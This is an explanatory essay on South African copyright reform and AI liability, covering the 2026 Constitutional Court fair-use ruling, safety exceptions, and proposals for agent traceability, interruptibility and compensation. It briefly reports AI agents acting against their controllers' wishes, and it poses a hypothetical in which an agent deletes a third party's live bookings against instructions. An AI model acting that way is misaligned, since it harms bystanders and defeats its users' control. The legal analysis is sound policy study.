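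But a country can't easily confine this protection to its own studios. Under the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, South Africa must generally protect foreign works on the same terms as local ones, so Rens's 2020 objection that the benefits would go mostly to rich countries still has some force. Sarumi and colleagues also cite South Africa as having begun to recognise AI as an author. But DABUS concerns patents, and the 1978 Act's rule on computer-generated works makes a person the author.

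### The Constitutional Court's judgment

On 26 June 2026 the Constitutional Court ruled on the president's objections to the Copyright Amendment Bill and upheld section 12A, the fair use provision. The judges found that the section was not vague and that its limits on owners' property rights were justified (Constitutional Court of South Africa, *Post Judgment Media Summary*, 2026). There is no evidence that Rens's work influenced the outcome.

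The court struck down five subsections on education, 12D(1) to (5). The law firm Spoor & Fisher (2026) explains that these would have let schools and universities copy works without permission, including whole textbooks in some circumstances. The majority held that the subsections went further than the right to education required and shifted the state's duty to pay for textbooks onto authors and publishers. Justice Majiedt dissented only on this point. He gave more weight to education and equality, and objected that the exceptions had never been in force, so nobody could yet know how they would affect publishers.

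The dissent is close to Rens's argument that the right to education limits copyright. But the majority's reasoning does not rule out his plan for textbooks, because he wanted the state to acquire the copyright when it bought them. The court also upheld a provision that lets authors release certain publicly funded research under open licences or in open archives, a modest version of something he had long asked for.

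The court did not decide whether the bill's royalty provisions were constitutional. These would give authors and performers a share of the income from their work even after they had sold the copyright. The president objected that the provisions applied retrospectively, but the court refused to consider this because he had not first put the objection to Parliament in the form he argued in court. The provisions might help a musician whose record company licenses her songs for AI training, but not if developers could lawfully train on the songs for free.

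The bill does not mention generative AI. The government published the first draft for comment in July 2015 (Constitutional Court of South Africa, *Ex parte President of the Republic of South Africa*, 2026), more than seven years before ChatGPT was released. Lawyers therefore have to infer from the court's general remarks what fair use would mean for AI training.

Adams & Adams' *Constitutional Court Delivers Landmark but Incomplete Copyright Ruling* (2026) gives the reading least favourable to Rens. The firm, which acted for one of the outside parties in the case, argues that the judgment rules out fair use for mass copying to build commercial systems whose outputs compete with the originals. It says the court made the risk of substitution a mandatory part of the fair use test and read the list of permitted purposes narrowly. The Centre on Knowledge Governance's *Constitutional Court Judgement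 on the Copyright Amendment Bill in South Africa* (2026) instead stresses the court's remarks that an open-ended exception adapts better than a closed list, and that excessive copyright can hold back innovation.

Even on Adams & Adams's reading, the translation company would have a reasonable defence, because its software doesn't compete with newspapers. The amapiano service would have a poor one. Neither could be confident of the result, because South African courts have virtually no precedents on fair use, as Thomas (2026) points out in *A decade in the making*.

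Adding "computational analysis" to section 12A would reduce this uncertainty but not remove it. The company could point to a purpose named in the Act, but it would still have to show that its use was fair. The amendment Rens and Hlomani proposed would therefore fall short of the clear authorisation their brief called for.

### Parliament after the judgment

The president can't sign the bill until Parliament has dealt with the five subsections. Acts Online's *Constitutional Court Rules on Copyright and Performers' Protection Amendment Bills* (2026) reports that the responsible committee will limit its review and public consultation to those subsections and any matching provisions in a companion bill on performers' rights. That would exclude Rens's amendments on computational analysis and human authorship.

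Adams & Adams want Parliament to reopen the bill more widely, commission an economic study and deal with generative AI. Rens's amendments would also need a wider review, but that review would give rights holders another chance to attack fair use. The Southern African Music Rights Organisation (SAMRO, 2026) has already said that stakeholders may challenge the provisions once they become law, and that creators need effective ways to earn from their work in a market full of AI content.

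In October 2026 the bill was still not law. Broughton (2026) reported in *Blind SA Takes Minister to Court Over Access to World Libraries* that Blind SA, an organisation of blind and visually impaired people, was waiting for the trade minister to decide what to put before Parliament. Blind SA wanted him to remove the five subsections and reintroduce the rest of the bill unchanged. Until some version passes, the 1978 Act's fair dealing rules continue to apply, and there is no exception written for what the translation company does.

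Parliament may also take up AI separately. Whitehead (2026) reported in *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft* that in November members were considering a dedicated AI Act while the government rewrote its national AI policy. The officials leading the rewrite told a parliamentary committee that they had no mandate to brief it. Copyright may not feature much in the new policy if it resembles others in Africa. CIPIT's *Artificial intelligence and intellectual property in Africa*, a study of the AI strategies of the African Union and seven countries, found that these strategies generally support intellectual property as a way to encourage innovation but give limited coverage to many of the new legal questions.

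## Safety exceptions and liability for harm caused by AI

### Patents, digital locks and unsafe devices

Rens first objected to anti-circumvention rules because of DVDs, but such rules also protect the software in cars and traffic lights, where a fault can injure someone. In *Who Is In Charge Here?*, Rens (2019) considered these machines. He observed that nobody is in charge of the internet, and argued that its decentralised governance is incompatible with the international intellectual property regime and that the two conflict over the Internet of Things.

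Rens warned that patents could make it harder to adopt common security standards. For example, a city that discovers strangers can take over its connected traffic lights might want every manufacturer to use the same standard for secure updates. The owner of a patented method in that standard can wait until manufacturers have built it into their products, then demand a high fee because they can't easily switch. This is called patent hold-up. If dozens of companies own patents on parts of one standard, their combined fees may be too high for makers of cheap devices, which is called royalty stacking.

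The city could instead hire an engineer to repair the lights it already owns. But if a digital lock protects their software, an anti-circumvention rule can make it illegal for her to examine or fix the lights.

The argument about locks is stronger than the one about patents. Smartphones depend on standards covered by thousands of patents, yet manufacturers still sell them cheaply, partly because standards bodies usually ask members to license their patents on reasonable terms. Under a ban on breaking locks, the engineer has nothing to negotiate unless the manufacturer agrees to help. But a country can have such a ban and still allow repairs. Since 2015, American officials have granted temporary exemptions for good-faith security research and reviewed them every three years.

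### Permission to inspect and modify AI

Rens extended the argument to AI in the submission he drafted for Research ICT Africa in 2020. He pointed out that AI was starting to control aircraft and surgery, where failures can kill people. People responsible for safety may have to modify a failing system quickly, and researchers may have to build a copy of it to find out what went wrong. Either act could infringe the owner's rights.

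Rens wanted WIPO to ask what exceptions would protect "responsible persons who are not rights holders" when they make an AI system safe or respond to a failure. Lawmakers could write one general safety exception or separate ones for patents, designs and copyright, and they would also need an exception to anti-circumvention rules. He also raised the possibility of exceptions to trade secrecy for algorithms that affect people's well-being without human oversight. He noted that examiners can learn about an algorithm by testing it on different data as well as by reading it.

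In a hospital, such exceptions would let an engineer copy the software of a surgical robot, break its digital lock and correct a dangerous setting. The manufacturer could object that a hurried repair may introduce a new fault and that patients will blame it for the fault. Parliament could respond by limiting the exception to hospitals, regulators and accredited researchers, but that would exclude the independent researchers who find many security flaws. Rens left this choice open by not defining "responsible persons".

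An exception also helps only people who have access to the software. The hospital has the robot in its operating theatre, but many AI agents run on a company's own servers, which outsiders can't reach even if they are allowed to break a lock. For those systems, the law would have to require the company to act.

### Who should pay when an agent causes harm

Rens had moved on to such duties by 2025. Rens and Haller report in the published summary of their paper on agentic AI that AI agents have sometimes acted against the wishes of the people controlling them. Their main concern is who should pay when an agent causes harm.

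Liability usually requires human intent, foreseeable harm or a clear chain of causation, and Rens and Haller think all of these are hard to establish for agents. An agent has no intent that a court would recognise, and the user who gave it the task may have wanted something harmless. Harm is hard to foresee because the user sets the goal but leaves the agent to work out how to achieve it. Causation is hard to prove because a developer trains the model, a service provider sells a product built on it, and a user sets the task.

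Foreseeability may be less of an obstacle than they suggest. South African courts generally ask whether a reasonable person would have foreseen the general kind of harm, not the exact way it happened. Someone who gives an agent access to a payment system can foresee that it might pay the wrong person. As people like Rens and Haller publish more evidence of agents ignoring instructions, it becomes harder for a company to argue that it could not have foreseen the harm.

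They want to adapt liability rules so that victims can hold service providers liable, because providers are often best able to pay compensation. This reason is weaker in much of Africa, where the provider may be a small start-up reselling access to an American company's model. Perhaps a better reason is that the provider usually decides what an agent can do without asking, such as spend money or delete files, so liability encourages the provider to set sensible limits.

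### The Flash Crash

Rens and Haller illustrate unclear responsibility with the Flash Crash, in which, they write, "AI-powered traders" caused trillions of dollars' worth of stock to lose value. This doesn't match the official findings. On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within the hour. In a joint report that September, the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission said that a large investor had used an automated program to sell $4.1 billion of futures contracts at a fixed percentage of recent trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed trading firms, also using automated programs, then passed the contracts rapidly among themselves.

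The investor's program followed a simple rule and was not an agent that chose its own methods, and the regulators could identify who had used it. Rens was more careful in 2020, when he blamed flash crashes on "algorithms". The case does support one of the paper's proposals, because the regulators took almost five months to work out and publish what had happened in one afternoon.

### Trace codes, interruption and source code

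That proposal is for trace codes, which would help investigators track correlated failures. The summary doesn't define them, but they would presumably be identifiers recording which system took an action. Suppose agents at forty companies all start paying invoices twice, and each company sees only one small accounting error. With trace codes, an investigator could find that all forty agents run on the same model and warn the other companies that use it.

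Rens and Haller would also require companies to make agents interruptible, so that someone can stop an action before it does more damage. This would do little to prevent harm that happens in less than a second. Stopping halfway can also cause harm, for example if an agent has cancelled a patient's old prescription but not yet ordered the new one. A useful rule would have to specify who may stop the agent and what state it must leave any unfinished task in.

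The paper's third safeguard, disclosure of source code, is meant to help people find the cause of faulty behaviour. It would work well for the program behind the Flash Crash, because anyone could have read the program's rule in the code. It would explain much less about an agent built on a large AI model, because the model's behaviour depends mainly on billions of numbers set during training. Investigators would learn more from a record of the agent's actions, or from the kind of testing Rens mentioned in 2020. Disclosure would also expose trade secrets, so companies would probably fight it harder than the other two proposals.

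### The later policy brief

Research ICT Africa returned to the subject in December 2025 with a policy brief, *Determining responsibility for agentic AI*. It is not clear whether Rens worked on it. The think tank's online catalogue lists the brief under Drew Haller alone, but it also lists only Rens for the July paper, whose suggested citation names both authors.

The brief keeps the demands for traceability and interruption and adds one for disclosure of datasets. It differs on who should pay, recommending that developers be responsible for "the technology they profit from". This suits the case of the small start-up, because the foreign developer has more money and can correct the model for everyone. But a South African victim might have to sue a company with no office or assets in the country. The law could let her sue either company and leave them to divide the cost by contract, which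 would achieve most of the aims of both proposals.

The brief also rejects tiered, risk-based regulation, in which a government sorts AI systems by how much harm they could do and puts the strictest duties on the most dangerous ones, as the European Union's AI Act does. According to Research ICT Africa, such schemes fail to take account of AI's present forms and its ability to adapt. Agents do make sorting difficult, because the same agent may book flights and handle medical records. However, a regulator could sort uses instead of agents and apply the strict rules only to the medical records. Without tiers, the rules would be either too strict for booking flights or too weak for handling medical records.

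### The Air Canada case and existing South African law

Research ICT Africa had earlier put more trust in existing law. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal decided the case of Jake Moffatt, who had booked a flight with Air Canada after his grandmother died. The airline's chatbot told him he could claim its bereavement discount afterwards. The airline then refused to pay because another page of its website excluded completed travel from the discount.

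Air Canada argued that it wasn't responsible for what its chatbot said. The tribunal disagreed. It found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that a customer need not work out which part of the site to believe. Research ICT Africa's *Misleading chatbots, corporate responsibility and the myth of unregulated AI*, which names no author, concludes from the case that governments should make the best use of existing laws before adding new ones.

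The article lists several South African rules that could produce the same result. The Consumer Protection Act prohibits misleading information about the price or conditions of a transaction (section 29) and requires sellers to correct a customer's apparent misunderstanding when silence would amount to misrepresentation (section 41). The Act's ban on unfair terms (section 48) would defeat a disclaimer hidden in a website's small print. The consumer commission can also recommend a binding code for an industry that uses chatbots.

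Section 71 of the Protection of Personal Information Act prohibits certain automated decisions that use personal data and seriously affect someone, unless a law or an approved code of conduct governs them. Research ICT Africa suggests that the Information Regulator, which approves these codes, could refuse to let companies disclaim responsibility for their automated systems.

The Moffatt case was easier than many cases about AI agents will be. The airline ran the chatbot, the victim was its own customer, and the mistake was a false statement about its own prices. The tribunal could rely on ordinary negligence because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The case is good evidence that a company can't treat its software as a separate person, but much weaker evidence about liability for harm to strangers when every company took care. The article accepts that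 some new regulation is necessary, but warns that companies may use the demand for new rules as a pretext to weaken existing ones.

### An unforeseen loss under two rules

A harder case might involve a guesthouse owner in Knysna who tells an AI agent to delete her expired bookings from a reservation system she shares with other businesses. Against her instructions, the agent also deletes a tour operator's live bookings, and he loses R200,000. The owner had set up the agent as instructed, the service provider had tested it properly, and the developer knew of no similar failure.

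Under fault-based liability, the tour operator must show that somebody was careless and that the carelessness caused his loss. IMDA, Singapore's regulator for information technology and media, considered a similar case in 2026. It thought it would be difficult to locate the fault, to show that anyone's care had fallen below the required standard, and to recover a loss that nobody could foresee. If everyone took reasonable care, the loss "falls where it lands", in the words of the law firm Hogan Lovells, and the tour operator bears the R200,000 himself, though he never used the agent and had no say in how it worked.

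However, if the provider had received three reports of the same fault the month before, the tour operator would have a good claim, because the provider could have foreseen the harm and should have acted. Trace codes would therefore strengthen even fault-based liability, since a company that can see a pattern of failures can no longer claim that the next one was unforeseeable.

Under strict liability, the tour operator need only prove that the agent caused his loss and how much he lost. If Parliament put this liability on the service provider, the provider would pay him R200,000 and, if it had 10,000 customers, could recover that by charging each of them R20 more. It might also recover some of it from the developer if their contract allowed. The tour operator would avoid a dispute between companies whose records he has never seen. He would still need a log of the agent's actions to prove that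 it deleted the bookings.

IMDA identified two drawbacks of strict liability. The provider's liability may have no clear limit, since one agent can harm many people, and people may become careless when somebody else pays. The guesthouse owner, for instance, might give her agent access to everything. Parliament could cap the compensation and let the provider recover part of it from a careless user. A cap would make the risk easier to insure, but it would leave the worst-affected victims without full compensation.

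The article on Air Canada doesn't mention that South Africa already has strict liability for some of these cases. Section 61 of the Consumer Protection Act makes producers, importers, distributors and retailers liable for harm from unsafe or defective goods without proof of negligence, and the Act counts software as goods. But the section covers financial loss only when it results from injury, illness or damage to property. It might help a patient injured by a surgical robot, but probably not the tour operator, who lost only bookings.

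### The case for new liability rules

The strongest support for Rens and Haller comes from cases in which an agent harms someone who didn't choose it. Medsker and Virmani argue in *The accountability vacuum* (2026) that companies are putting agents into clinics, legal work and live computer systems before law and regulation are ready. They stress that people cannot simply undo the results when an agent deletes a database or advises a patient.

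An analysis on the legal news site Africa Legal suggests that South African law already covers much of this. On this analysis, an organisation that uses an AI agent is like a person who has authorised someone to act for them, so the agent's authorised transactions bind the organisation. If managers supervise the agent poorly or tacitly accept its output, a court may stop them from later denying that they authorised it. Third parties can sue in delict, the South African law of civil wrongs, where courts consider foreseeability, causation, the precautions taken and legal policy.

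These principles would resolve a dispute over an agent that ordered too much stock, because the supplier had reason to believe that the order was genuine. They help the tour operator less, because he made no deal with the guesthouse and his claim in delict depends on carelessness that he can't prove. A court could use the policy element to extend liability, but he would have to pay for the lawsuit that tested it.

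Rahmat Lim & Partners' *IMDA issues discussion paper on legal responsibility for AI agents* (2026) notes that the Singapore officials' discussion paper makes no specific policy recommendations. According to Rajah & Tann Asia, the working group accepted that liability generally falls on those who are at fault or have taken on an obligation. That principle counts against making a careful provider pay. But Hogan Lovells reports that the discussion paper also suggests considering how the companies involved share an agent's benefits, which favours making those who earn money from the agent pay for its accidents.

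### The withdrawn national AI policy

The South African government proposed another way to compensate people like the tour operator. The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies' *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026), published for comment on 10 April, included an "AI Insurance Superfund". The fund would pay people and organisations harmed by AI when it was hard to determine who was liable. The department modelled it on the Road Accident Fund, the state body that compensates people injured in road accidents and is funded mainly by a fuel levy.

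A fund could pay a victim even if the provider was bankrupt or abroad. But the Road Accident Fund is an odd model, because claimants must generally prove that a driver was negligent or otherwise at fault. A fund that copied this rule would reject the tour operator's claim for the same reason a court would. The Road Accident Fund also has well-known problems, and The Citizen's *SA Draft AI Policy unveils superfund and sweeping oversight framework* calls it "embattled".

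The passages proposing the superfund don't specify who would pay into it. If taxpayers did, providers would have less reason to prevent accidents than under Rens and Haller's plan. A levy on providers that rose with the number of claims against them would preserve much of that incentive.

In other respects, the department's position was close to Research ICT Africa's. It wanted every institution that uses AI to name an accountable official or entity, and it proposed an ombudsperson to hear complaints about automated decisions. However, it chose risk tiers inspired by the EU's AI Act, an approach the policy brief had rejected four months earlier.

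The draft lasted barely two weeks. The minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew it on 26 April after his department confirmed that its reference list contained fictitious sources (SAnews, *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy*, 2026). According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), at least 10% of the academic references were invented. The invented references discredited the document, but they have little bearing on whether a compensation fund is a good idea. A government notice dated 12 June formally withdrew the draft, according to ITWeb's *SA's draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026).

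Malatsi appointed an independent panel of experts, and in May the government aimed to publish a new draft for comment in January 2027 (Reuters, *South Africa targets January 2027 for revised AI policy after earlier withdrawal*, 2026). Publication was later delayed. In *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline*, van Rooyen (2026) reported that the new version was due before cabinet by March 2027 and that the public could comment only after that.
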